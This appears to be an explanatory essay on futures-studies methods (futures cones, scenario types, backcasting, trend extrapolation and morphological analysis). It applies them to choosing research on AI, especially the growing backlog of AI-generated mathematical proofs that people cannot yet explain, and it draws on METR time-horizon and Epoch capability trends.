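# Probable and preferable futures: using scenario cones and enabling conditions to choose targets for action research on AI

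## Kinds of future, and what the method sets out to do

Futures studies examines how the future might turn out and what people can do about it now. Its tools can help researchers decide which questions about artificial intelligence to work on, and recent mathematics is a good example. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote a day later, in *The Mathocalypse*, that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. The journalist Ella Markianos (2026) described the general situation in a headline: *AI is solving math problems faster than humans can understand the solutions*.

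A group of people first works out the baseline, the single future that follows if present trends continue. The group then takes one or more of those trends to an extreme to produce what-if futures, which are speculations for study, not predictions. It places each future in the futures cone, a diagram that opens from the present and sorts imagined futures by how likely or credible people judge them to be, and decides which ones it would prefer. It then reasons backwards from a chosen future to the conditions that would bring it about or block it, a step futurists call backcasting. Some of those conditions become the targets of action research, in which researchers intervene, observe the result and revise the picture. The parts come from separate traditions (futures studies, speculative design and action research), and the combination has no recognised founder.

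### The classes of future

The best-known cone is by Joseph Voros, who began using an early version in 2000 as a foresight analyst at Swinburne University in Australia. In *The Futures Cone, use and history*, Voros (2017) gives most classes their own verb: a possible future *might* happen, a plausible one *could* happen, a probable one is *likely to* happen, and a preferable one *should* happen. The table lists his tests alongside example futures for mathematics. The examples are invented, and another group might well place them differently.

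| Class | Test | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | Anything after the present moment, including what nobody can imagine | None, since an example would have to be imaginable |
| Preposterous | People judge it ridiculous or impossible | Mathematicians everywhere lose all curiosity about why theorems are true |
| Possible | It might happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet | A reader absorbs a million-line proof directly, through some unknown technology |
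| Plausible | It could happen, given what people now know about how the world works | Journals accept theorems on a proof-checking program's word alone |
| Probable | It is likely, usually because present trends point to it | AI systems produce more results next year, and specialists explain a minority of them |
| Projected (the baseline) | It continues the past through the present | The backlog of unexplained results keeps growing at its present rate |
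| Preferable | Some person or group thinks it ought to happen | Every important AI proof gets an explanation that a graduate student can follow |

A possible future may depend on knowledge that nobody has yet, while a plausible one fits what people already understand about physical laws and social processes. Voros's example of a possible future is warp drive, which would need new physics. A future is probable if there is also evidence that things are heading that way, usually a trend and often a quantitative one. The baseline is the only class with a single member, and Voros is willing to call it the most probable of the probable futures. He adds that different people will project different baselines, so there is one per person.

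The classes nest. In set notation:

baseline ∈ Probable ⊂ Plausible ⊂ Possible ⊂ Imaginable ⊂ Potential

A probable future is therefore also plausible and possible, but people normally name it by the smallest class that contains it. Preposterous futures are those that people can imagine but refuse to believe in, so they fall between the Possible and the Imaginable. Potential futures that no one has imagined lie outside the cone. Voros concludes from these that failing to imagine a future does nothing to prevent it, which is easy to forget in a workshop.

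These placements are subjective judgments made in the present, so the same idea can change class over time. Voros's standard example is the Apollo 11 Moon landing, which went through most of the classes from preposterous to projected and then became history. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, made a similar change in twelve years. In 2014 it appeared in a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and a day later independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checking programs. Someone could reasonably have called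 that future merely possible in 2014, so a cone is of little use without a date.

Voros lets preferable futures fall into any class from projected to preposterous, because people can want the baseline or something that everyone around them finds absurd. *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022) compares 14 versions of the cone, including one by the designers Dunne and Raby that puts the preferable where the probable meets the plausible. This placement implies that what people want is never very far from what they expect. Voros's version allows any distance between the two, and that distance matters a good deal when choosing research. If a group's preferred future is also its baseline, the conditions worth studying are those that might disrupt the present course. If the preferred future is far from the baseline, the group has to ask which of the conditions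 for it are missing.

The same future can also be preferable to some people and repugnant to others. In *Around the future in eighty worlds*, Chambers revisits the Moon landing, which the dominant story of the 1960s presents as the American dream. Civil rights activists at the time attacked the spending of millions on it while many Americans could not afford food or housing. Gall and colleagues therefore specify who prefers a future, and why, when they label it "preferable". Mathematicians disagree about preferable futures too. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) holds that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. By that measure, a future full of unexplained proofs is a poor one, however many theorems it contains. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on one of the problems that OpenAI's release settled.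 She found the AI's proof nearly unreadable, but in messages that Aaronson published, she could imagine mathematics being "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, with AI helping them check and carry out those ideas.

### How the cone took shape

The vocabulary is older than the diagram. In articles of 1974 and 1981, the futurist Roy Amara wrote of possible, probable and preferable futures, and many of his colleagues specialised in exploring the possible, analysing the probable or trying to shape the preferable. Henchey's *Making sense of futures studies* (1978) used four classes, adding plausible futures. The addition is useful because a future that depends on unknown physics and one that depends on a change in journal policy would otherwise both count as "possible", although a researcher can work towards only the second.

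The cone came out of military planning. Gall and colleagues think a group within the US Department of Defense most likely developed the first one in late 1986. Charles Taylor of the US Army War College published it in 1990 as the "cone of plausibility". His 1993 revision covered 1990 to 2025, with the paths of four scenarios inside the cone and four wild cards (improbable events with very large effects) outside it. Taylor also drew a second cone extending into the past.

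In 1994, Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold drew Henchey's four classes as a cone while writing about the future of health after a consultation for the World Health Organization. Voros adapted their diagram and learned of Taylor's only some years later. He published his own version in 2003 and an extended one in 2017. He added the preposterous class because he found that a cone ending at the possible left no room for ideas that people refuse, sometimes vehemently, even to entertain. He cites the futurist James Dator, who holds that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous. For a few years Voros also had a class for the predicted future, the one that somebody claims *will* happen, but he dropped it because it obscured the openness he wanted the cone to encourage.

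The 14 cones that Gall and colleagues collected all show time as a straight line and a widening range of futures, but they differ on nine of the eleven features compared. A cone helps people sort and explain futures that they have produced by other means, and Gall and colleagues warn against mistaking it for a way of making scenarios. Critics also dispute some of what the cone implies, including that time runs in a straight line. A finished cone is therefore only one stage in the method, because researchers still need to identify the conditions that would enable the futures in it.

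### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reviewed the many published definitions of a scenario and built a shared one from their parts. Under this definition, a scenario is set in the future, refers to external forces there, takes the form of a story, and should be both possible and plausible. Some what-if futures would fail this definition at first, because a trend taken to its extreme can end up well outside what anyone finds plausible.

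Herman Kahn, who helped to develop scenarios at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, was more relaxed about this. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008) reproduces his reply to the complaint that scenarios can lose touch with reality. He wrote that a scenario is not a predictive device and that an unrealistic one can still help a discussion, if only by letting people point out what is unrealistic about it. The method uses Kahn's looser standard when a group is producing futures, and Spaniol and Rowland's stricter test when the group places them in the cone.

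The most useful way to sort scenarios is by what their users want to know. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) distinguish predictive scenarios, which address what will happen; exploratory scenarios, which address what can happen; and normative scenarios, which address how someone can reach a specific target. Each category has two types, and Goeminne and Mutombo give the question for each type in *The Field of Scenarios*.

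Predictive scenarios include forecasts, which describe what will happen if the most likely development unfolds, and "what-if scenarios", which describe what will happen if a specified event occurs in the near future. Exploratory scenarios can be external or strategic. External scenarios deal with factors that the user cannot control. For example, mathematicians might ask what can happen to the supply of AI proofs regardless of what they do. Strategic scenarios include the user's own choices, such as what can happen if journals reject proofs that nobody can explain. Normative scenarios start from a target, such as an explanation for every important theorem. A preserving scenario reaches the target by adjusting the present system of journals and peer review. A transforming scenario is for cases where the present system blocks the change, for instance because it rewards people for the number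 of theorems they produce but not for explaining them.

The term "what-if" is used in different ways. The what-if scenarios of Börjeson and colleagues are predictive: they are sets of short-term forecasts that fork at a single event. In this method, a what-if future is exploratory, because it takes a trend to an extreme to see what that would involve. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 computing papers that use scenarios to explore emerging technologies, 21 of them mainly about AI. They list "what-if scenarios" and "speculative design" among many names for much the same practice, and they worry that people who know it by one name miss what others have learned under another.

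The method draws on all three categories. Its baseline is predictive in spirit, its what-if futures are exploratory, and its reasoning backwards from a preferable future is normative. Goeminne and Mutombo expect most actual scenarios to be hybrids of this kind. One example is *White Paper on Business of 6G* (2020), a study of future mobile networks. In workshops during the first four months of 2020, professionals from different fields identified 146 forces and wrote 12 scenarios. The project then used backcasting to connect the scenarios with technology options. For AI, the exploratory part is probably the most important. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), which is about generative AI in the news, describes exploratory scenarios as the most suitable type for assessing AI's effects, since they start from the present and give people a framework for developing and testing policies.

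### Forecasts, extrapolations and what-if futures

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and continuing it forward. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date so that someone can score it. People often treat the two as the same. In *European Energy Vision 2060*, Barani, Löffler and colleagues (2025) describe forecasting as mostly trend analysis that extrapolates to the one most probable future. But they call the European Commission's Reference Scenario, which extends existing policies and current trends in energy, transport and emissions, a projection and not a forecast. The Commission uses it as a baseline for comparing proposed policies, so it is still useful if a new policy changes the trend and the future it describes never arrives.

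*The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report, rested on a computer model called World3, which simulated population, production and resource use. Goeminne and Mutombo attribute a later lull in futures work partly to World3's predictions turning out wrong. In their view, much of the distrust came from readers mistaking an extrapolation for a forecast, because the model had shown where the world was heading if no profound change occurred.

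What-if futures invite the same mistake, and more strongly, because they are often vivid. The table sets out the differences.

| | Trend extrapolation | Forecast | What-if futures and their conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Where does this curve go if nothing changes? | What will happen, by when, and how probably? | What would have to be true for this future to come about, or to be blocked? |
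| Inputs | A series of past data and a choice of curve | Data, models, past frequencies, expert judgment | Present trends, imagination, causal knowledge, and the values of the people taking part |
| Output | One continued line, which can serve as a baseline | A claim with a probability and a date | Several futures placed in a cone, and a list of conditions for each |
| What counts as success | Later data stay near the curve | The event occurs, or many such events occur about as often as the forecaster said | Someone finds a condition to investigate or change, and learns from doing so |
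| What counts as failure | Later data leave the curve although the assumptions held | The event does not occur, or the stated probabilities prove badly off | Nobody can find a condition to investigate or change |

The last row matters most. A forecast fails if the event does not occur, whereas a what-if future fails if it reveals no condition that anyone can investigate or change. (Forecasts with probabilities have to be judged over many events, so about seven in ten of the events given a 70 per cent chance should occur.) A what-if future can therefore succeed without coming true. If a group imagines a bad future, the best result is that they work out what it depends on and prevent it by removing one of those conditions.

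One objection to this standard is that it means nobody who writes a what-if future can ever be wrong, and the objection has some merit. *White Paper on Business of 6G* accepts that the reliability and validity of its scenarios cannot be directly controlled, because scenarios are about the future. But people can check the conditions, because a claim that one thing depends on another is about how the world works now and can be false.

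Here are two invented what-if futures for mathematics. In the first, AI has made mathematics meaningless by 2040. As it stands, this scenario fails because it contains nothing that a person could measure or alter, however moving it may be. In the second, every important theorem arrives as computer-checked code, and no living person can say why it is true. For that to happen, among other things, proofs would have to stay too long to read, and journals and conferences would have to keep giving credit for results that nobody has explained.

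There is already some evidence on length. Alpöge released his proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes that as too much for any human to digest. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and suggested that much of it might prove unnecessary. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has since compressed it to some 76,000 lines. That is less than half of one per cent of the original, but 76,000 lines of code are still not an explanation. Researchers can find out whether machine-made proofs are unreadable because the mathematics is that hard or because nobody has tidied them up, and the two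 answers call for different work.

An enabling condition is a state of affairs that makes a future possible or markedly more likely. For example, readable proofs are an enabling condition for the future in which mathematicians understand what AI has proved. For a future F and an enabling condition C, P(F | C) is well above P(F | not C), and if F cannot happen without C, P(F | not C) is zero. The link must also be causal, because changing something that merely accompanies a future will not make that future more likely.

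In action research, researchers change a real situation together with the people in it, observe the effects, and use them to plan the next change. This approach would suit the rules for academic credit, since the people in charge of them are already making changes. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that works of conference quality done almost entirely by AI are becoming more frequent in theoretical computer science, and proposes that conferences handle submissions in separate tracks. The organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, have limited authors to 20 papers each for 2027, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. An action researcher would try out a rule with organisers like these, count how many of the accepted results somebody can explain a year later, and use the count to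 revise the rule.

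## Drawing the baseline from present AI trends

To tell whether a new rule for AI-written papers made any difference, conference organisers need a baseline, which is an idea of what would have happened without the rule. A group draws the baseline first because it has to decide where a trend is heading without intervention before it can push that trend to an extreme or say how far a preferred future is from the expected one.

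To draw a baseline, the group chooses something to measure, a period of past data, a curve to fit to those data and an end date for the projection. It then states how wrong the result could be. Two careful people can make these choices differently and get very different baselines. The clearest example is probably the most closely watched trend in AI, from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

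### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR's measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

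p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half, so H is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, and it is always shorter.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works, since agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length and doesn't apply to each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers.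 The human times are for a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project.

Measurements of real work give much lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. This suggests that agents succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that estimates based on METR's benchmark are more than 30 times too high for such work. Some of the gap was predictable, because a specialist can finish a task in their field up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers.

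The two kinds of measurement agree more closely on growth, at least for harder tasks. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35 per cent) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could manage at that modest success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. But at 80 per cent success, Naam finds much slower growth than METR's trend implies. METR's figures therefore suit a group that wants to know what AI can do on tidy, checkable problems, while a group asking when AI can run a research project needs something more like OpenAI's.

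### The same 27 hours, one year later

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the best public models had reached a 50 per cent horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after m months it will be:

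H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.33 times a year. That multiplies it by about 10, so 27 hours becomes roughly 270, almost seven working weeks. In March 2025 METR had estimated a doubling time of seven months. At that rate the horizon doubles only 1.71 times a year, and 27 hours becomes about 90, a little over two working weeks.

Much of this difference comes from the choice of period. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its trend with 228 tasks instead of 170 and gave separate doubling times for data starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. The table applies each doubling time to the same 27 hours.

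| Start of the data | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | about 98 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | about 187 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | about 469 hours |

METR rounds the first doubling time up from about six and a half months to seven, which is why 98 is slightly above 90. All three series end at the same point, but the last answer is nearly five times the first.

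Fitting a trend to a long period smooths out noise but requires assuming that whatever drove progress in 2019 still drives it. A short period picks up recent changes, but the trend then depends on a handful of models. The typical error is to pick the period that gives the most striking answer. It is better to pick a starting date when there is a reason, independent of the curve, to think something changed. September 2024 is a good candidate because that is when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived.

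The choice of curve also needs a reason. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejects a logistic curve, which would level off at a ceiling, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve also looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a fair reason to leave a ceiling out of the fit, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

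Equal multiples of time may not represent equal progress, either. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's revised estimates, the leading models crossed the 3-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 (under 4 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 (an hour), so a fit that starts in 2023 includes some relatively easy doublings.

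The last choice is how far ahead to extend the baseline, and for choosing research it should probably stop at about a year. The two projections differ by a factor of three after one year and by more than nine after two. At two years, doubling every 3.6 months gives about 2,700 hours, well over a working year, while doubling every seven months gives about 290.

Uncertainty about the level of the trend should be separated from uncertainty about its growth rate. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that its limited choice of tasks often makes the horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post from November (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. An error in the level shifts the forecast by a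 fixed time. If the true horizon is half of 27 hours, everything on the curve happens one doubling, or 3.6 months, later. An error in the doubling time, however, makes the forecast less accurate every month. METR may have caused such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

Under this baseline, the best public models will have a 50 per cent time horizon of about 270 hours on self-contained software tasks by November 2027. Extrapolating from METR's published rates gives a range of 90 to 470 hours. This range is not a confidence interval, which would be wider.

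### A check from a different index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fits straight lines through the scores of models that held the record when they came out. Reasoning models have raised the record by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the line for earlier kinds of model, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year.

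Someone extending the slower line in February 2025 would have predicted a record of about 146 for November 2026. Epoch's November newsletter gives the actual record as 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set that month. The faster line, which uses record models up to June 2026, comes much closer. It gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The new record is above the trend, at the upper edge of the interval, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The pace may be starting to change again, but two models are not much to fit a new line to. A cautious baseline would keep the 14 points a year, which leads to about 183 in December 2027, with a note that recent models have scored above the trend.

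In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the data by date instead of by type of model. It placed the break in April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, so the acceleration appears with either way of dividing the data. It may depend on the subject, though. Epoch AI warns that the measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is right. Proving theorems fits that description, but there is no reason to assume that explaining them to people, which a computer can't easily check, has sped up at the same rate.

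### The baseline for mathematics

Neither trend measures how many mathematical results there are, or how many of them people understand. The quantity of most interest is the backlog of unexplained results. If B is the backlog at the start of a year, R the number of new results that year and U the number that people explain, the backlog a year later is B + R − U. Nobody publishes U, so a group has to use indirect measures.

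One present trend is the growth in submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665 submissions. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* gives about 800 for the two previous editions. This most likely means 800 each, in which case submissions have roughly doubled. If 800 is the combined total, they have roughly quadrupled, so the figure is worth confirming before anyone extrapolates from it. The increase came despite a new limit of five papers per author, and the committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. But the count includes papers written without AI, and it doesn't show how many submissions are new or correct.

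Submissions for 2028 would reach about 3,500 if they doubled again, or about 2,500 if they rose by the same number as before. Two data points are too few to tell which kind of growth this is, because almost any curve would fit them.

Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that about half of new papers across mathematics disclosed AI contributions by late November. This single figure doesn't establish a trend. The share will also rise if mathematicians become more willing to disclose AI contributions. Because it cannot exceed 100 per cent, an exponential would be the wrong curve for it even with years of data.

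Programming has had the same flood of AI output for longer, and two studies from 2026 measured its effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise, so more output need not mean worse output. However, a low revert rate shows only that the code kept working, not that anyone understands it, just as a proof checker can show that a theorem is true without showing that anyone understands the proof.

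According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not keep up. Most of the gain was lost somewhere between writing code and shipping a product. The equivalent in mathematics could be a large rise in proofs and a much smaller rise in theorems that other people use.

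A baseline for the backlog depends heavily on which of these increases R resembles. In an invented example, mathematicians produce 1,000 results this year and explain 900 of them, and the number they can explain grows by 10 per cent a year. If results double every year, the backlog grows by about 10,700 over the next three years. If results grow by 30 per cent a year, the backlog grows by about 1,900 over the same period. The first backlog would be too large for any plausible group of readers, but a determined effort might clear the second.

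Given the evidence available in December 2026, a reasonable baseline through the end of 2027 is that more than half of new mathematics papers disclose AI contributions, STOC receives 2,500 to 3,500 submissions for its 2028 edition, most machine-checked results are correct, and people explain a smaller share of all results than they do now. The last forecast matters most and has the least data behind it. A group could improve it considerably by asking specialists which of a random sample of recent results they could explain to a student.

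### What extrapolation cannot supply

A trend curve does not show what is causing the trend. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, investigating why the company's models were improving faster. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

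Both explanations fit the trend so far, but they predict different futures. If AI is speeding up its own development, the trend could steepen further. If money is responsible, it should flatten when investors are no longer willing to wait for returns. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

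The baseline also needs evidence from outside the trend about what could limit it. For a report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI extended the trends in computing power, electricity and data, then examined separately whether each could continue. It judged that the bottlenecks could probably be overcome. METR saw no major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion. In mathematics, an obvious limit is how many people can read a difficult proof and how many hours they have for it, and a graph of submissions doesn't show when that limit will be reached.

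Extrapolating a curve also assumes that policy won't change. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of AI development shortly before METR published its findings, and a law or an agreement between companies could change the trend within months. On a smaller scale, STOC could lower its limit from five papers per author to two, and the extrapolation to 3,500 would no longer hold.

People also react to the extrapolation itself. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic try to outdo each other on METR's chart, and how companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping it rising. The trend may continue partly because so many people have bet on it. A gloomy baseline can instead lead people to prevent what it predicts. If mathematicians believe the backlog will soon be unmanageable, some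 may start explaining results instead of producing more.

Finally, an extrapolation does not show whether the projected outcome is good. A baseline of 3,500 submissions may delight an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true, but it will probably dismay someone who shares Harris's view that mathematics exists to expand human understanding.

### Why draw one anyway

Asking experts what they expect may not make up for what is missing, because informed people have often expected less from AI than simple trends implied, or than AI went on to deliver. METR's seven-month doubling time, applied to the horizon of about an hour in March 2025, gives around seven hours for November 2026. The measured figure was 27 hours, on harder tasks. The extrapolation was far too low, but anyone who felt sure that progress would level off was further off.

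In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes basing a forecast on the long-run trend. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Less than two months later, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. METR reported 27 hours in November, so the forecast of 24 now looks fairly accurate, although the change of tasks makes the comparison loose.

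Expert judgment that doesn't start from a trend can do worse. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR estimated a speedup of about two times. Extrapolating the old pace would also have missed that acceleration. So the record better supports starting from a trend and adjusting it for stated reasons, as Cotra did, than trusting the trend alone.

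Choosing an extreme what-if future also requires a baseline. In March 2025, the seven-month doubling trend implied a time horizon of about 24 hours by November 2027. A scenario in which AI agents complete 270-hour projects by then would have been more than ten times that length, and a good subject for speculation. On the figures of November 2026, the same scenario is the baseline, so a group that wants to explore an extreme has to go well past it.

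## Pushing present trends to their extremes

To make a what-if future, a group picks trends that are already visible, takes each to its limit, combines them, and describes the resulting world in concrete terms. Mathematics has three obvious candidates: AI systems prove more theorems each year, some of their proofs are too long for anyone to read, and people can get credit for results they cannot explain.

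The extreme depends on the quantity being measured. The share of papers with AI contributions reaches its limit when every paper has them. The number of theorems has no ceiling, so the group has to choose a value so high that present arrangements would fail. Suppose a field has 200 specialists who can each study ten difficult proofs a year, or 2,000 in total. If the field produced 2,500 new results a year, it would be busier than now but recognisable. If it produced 200,000, the specialists could study only one in a hundred and would need a completely different way of deciding which ones matter.

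The group combines trends because one can change the effect of another. If AI proved a hundred times as many theorems but the proofs stayed short, a mathematician could still look up any result and follow it. If the proofs were also unreadable, looking them up would not help the mathematician understand them. And if universities hired people for the number of theorems they produced, nobody would have much reason to make the proofs readable.

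### Asking "what if"

The quickest way to start is with a question, such as "What if nobody could explain any new theorem?" Such questions are common in speculative design, which uses imagined products to prompt discussion of how things could be. In *Speculative Everything*, the designers Dunne and Raby (2013) set two conditions for their scenarios. A scenario should be scientifically possible, and a believable series of events should lead to it from today, even if the designer invents every event. They are willing to stretch everything else, including ethics and economics, to breaking point.

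Their project *United Micro Kingdoms* illustrates the last step, concrete description. They divided an imaginary future England into four regions, each with its own politics and technology, and presented each one mainly through its transport. In one region, markets and digital technology run everything. The dashboard of its self-driving car shows money against time, because companies charge passengers for every square metre of road and every millisecond. In another, communists live on a nuclear-powered train three kilometres long. They have plenty of energy, but they can admit a newcomer only when somebody leaves. Dunne and Raby wanted each region to show a trade-off, and a dashboard or an admissions rule shows one faster than a paragraph of political theory. The equivalent for mathematics might be a referee's form on which the only question is whether the code compiled.

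Speculative design gives less help with the other steps. Cardenas Cordova, Kelly and Rezayan reviewed 52 academic works in *A systematic literature review of the speculative design process* and found that nine used what-if questions to choose an issue. Only two chose one by asking what problems would follow if existing systems, values and beliefs persisted, the closest approach to extending a present trend. The review also reports complaints that speculative design has no common foundation, which makes it hard to teach and evaluate. A group that wants to defend its choice of futures will probably need a more systematic method.

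### Producing a set of futures

A what-if question produces one future at a time, and people tend to base it on what already worries them. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, found that if terrorism or energy dominates the news, it also dominates the futures people imagine. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) lists eight categories of techniques for producing a more varied set, with 23 variations in total, but three techniques cover most of what a group studying AI is likely to need.

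Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios*, describe the two-axis grid as the most widely used approach in scenario planning. The group chooses two important uncertainties and takes each to opposite extremes, so the four corners of the grid become four futures. The uncertainties should be independent, or some corners will be very hard to fill. Policy Horizons Canada (2018), the Canadian government's foresight unit, considers this the simplest method but reports that many users of it and similar methods become frustrated when a problem is complex.

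Dator's own technique starts from four kinds of future: continued growth, collapse, discipline (a society that lives within strict limits) and transformation. He collected images of the future from corporate plans, laws, science fiction and opinion polls, and concluded that nearly all of them fit one of these groups. The Institute for the Future suggests taking any topic and asking what it would look like in each. For mathematics, growth might mean ever more papers in the present journals. In a collapse, people might stop trusting published theorems. Discipline could mean a quota on publications, and transformation could mean that people give up proving theorems and mathematics becomes a different activity.

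These futures differ more than high, medium and low versions of the same trend, because each rests on a different idea of how the world works. Dator refuses to call any of them a best or worst case, since even a disaster has winners. He asks workshop participants to suspend disbelief and make the best of the world they find themselves in. After that, they discuss how much they like it, and name five things that people should do now to reach its good parts and five to prevent its bad ones. These two lists lead fairly directly to research.

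He also claims that all four futures are equally probable in the long run, which is hard to accept for any particular topic. The claim works better as a rule for giving each future equal time in a workshop, with probabilities estimated in a separate step.

The third technique, morphological analysis, can handle many uncertainties at once. The group lists the factors that matter and the values each could take, generates every combination, and deletes those that make no sense.

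| Technique | What it produces | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if question | One vivid future at a time | Time is short, or the group wants a public discussion | The result depends heavily on who is asking |
| Two-axis grid | Four futures | Two independent uncertainties clearly matter more than the rest | Everything else has to fit around those two |
| Dator's archetypes | Four futures of different kinds | People keep producing versions of the same future | The four kinds are the same whatever the topic |
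| Morphological analysis | Hundreds of combinations, cut to a handful | Many factors interact, and the group has months | Cutting the list takes a great deal of judgment |

Groups often mix these techniques. Dunne and Raby based their four regions on a political chart with axes for economic and personal freedom. A group with one day for AI and mathematics could use Dator's archetypes in the morning to imagine futures other than the baseline, then build a grid from the two uncertainties its members argued about most.

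### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

Between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used morphological analysis to write scenarios for advanced AI. Its team started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research, and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. For example, it dropped job losses because they depend largely on how much AI can do by itself, which another parameter already covered.

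The team turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a definition. The answer to "Automated AI R&D" is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The answer to "Multilateral AI safety agreement" is yes if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on developing the most powerful models. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

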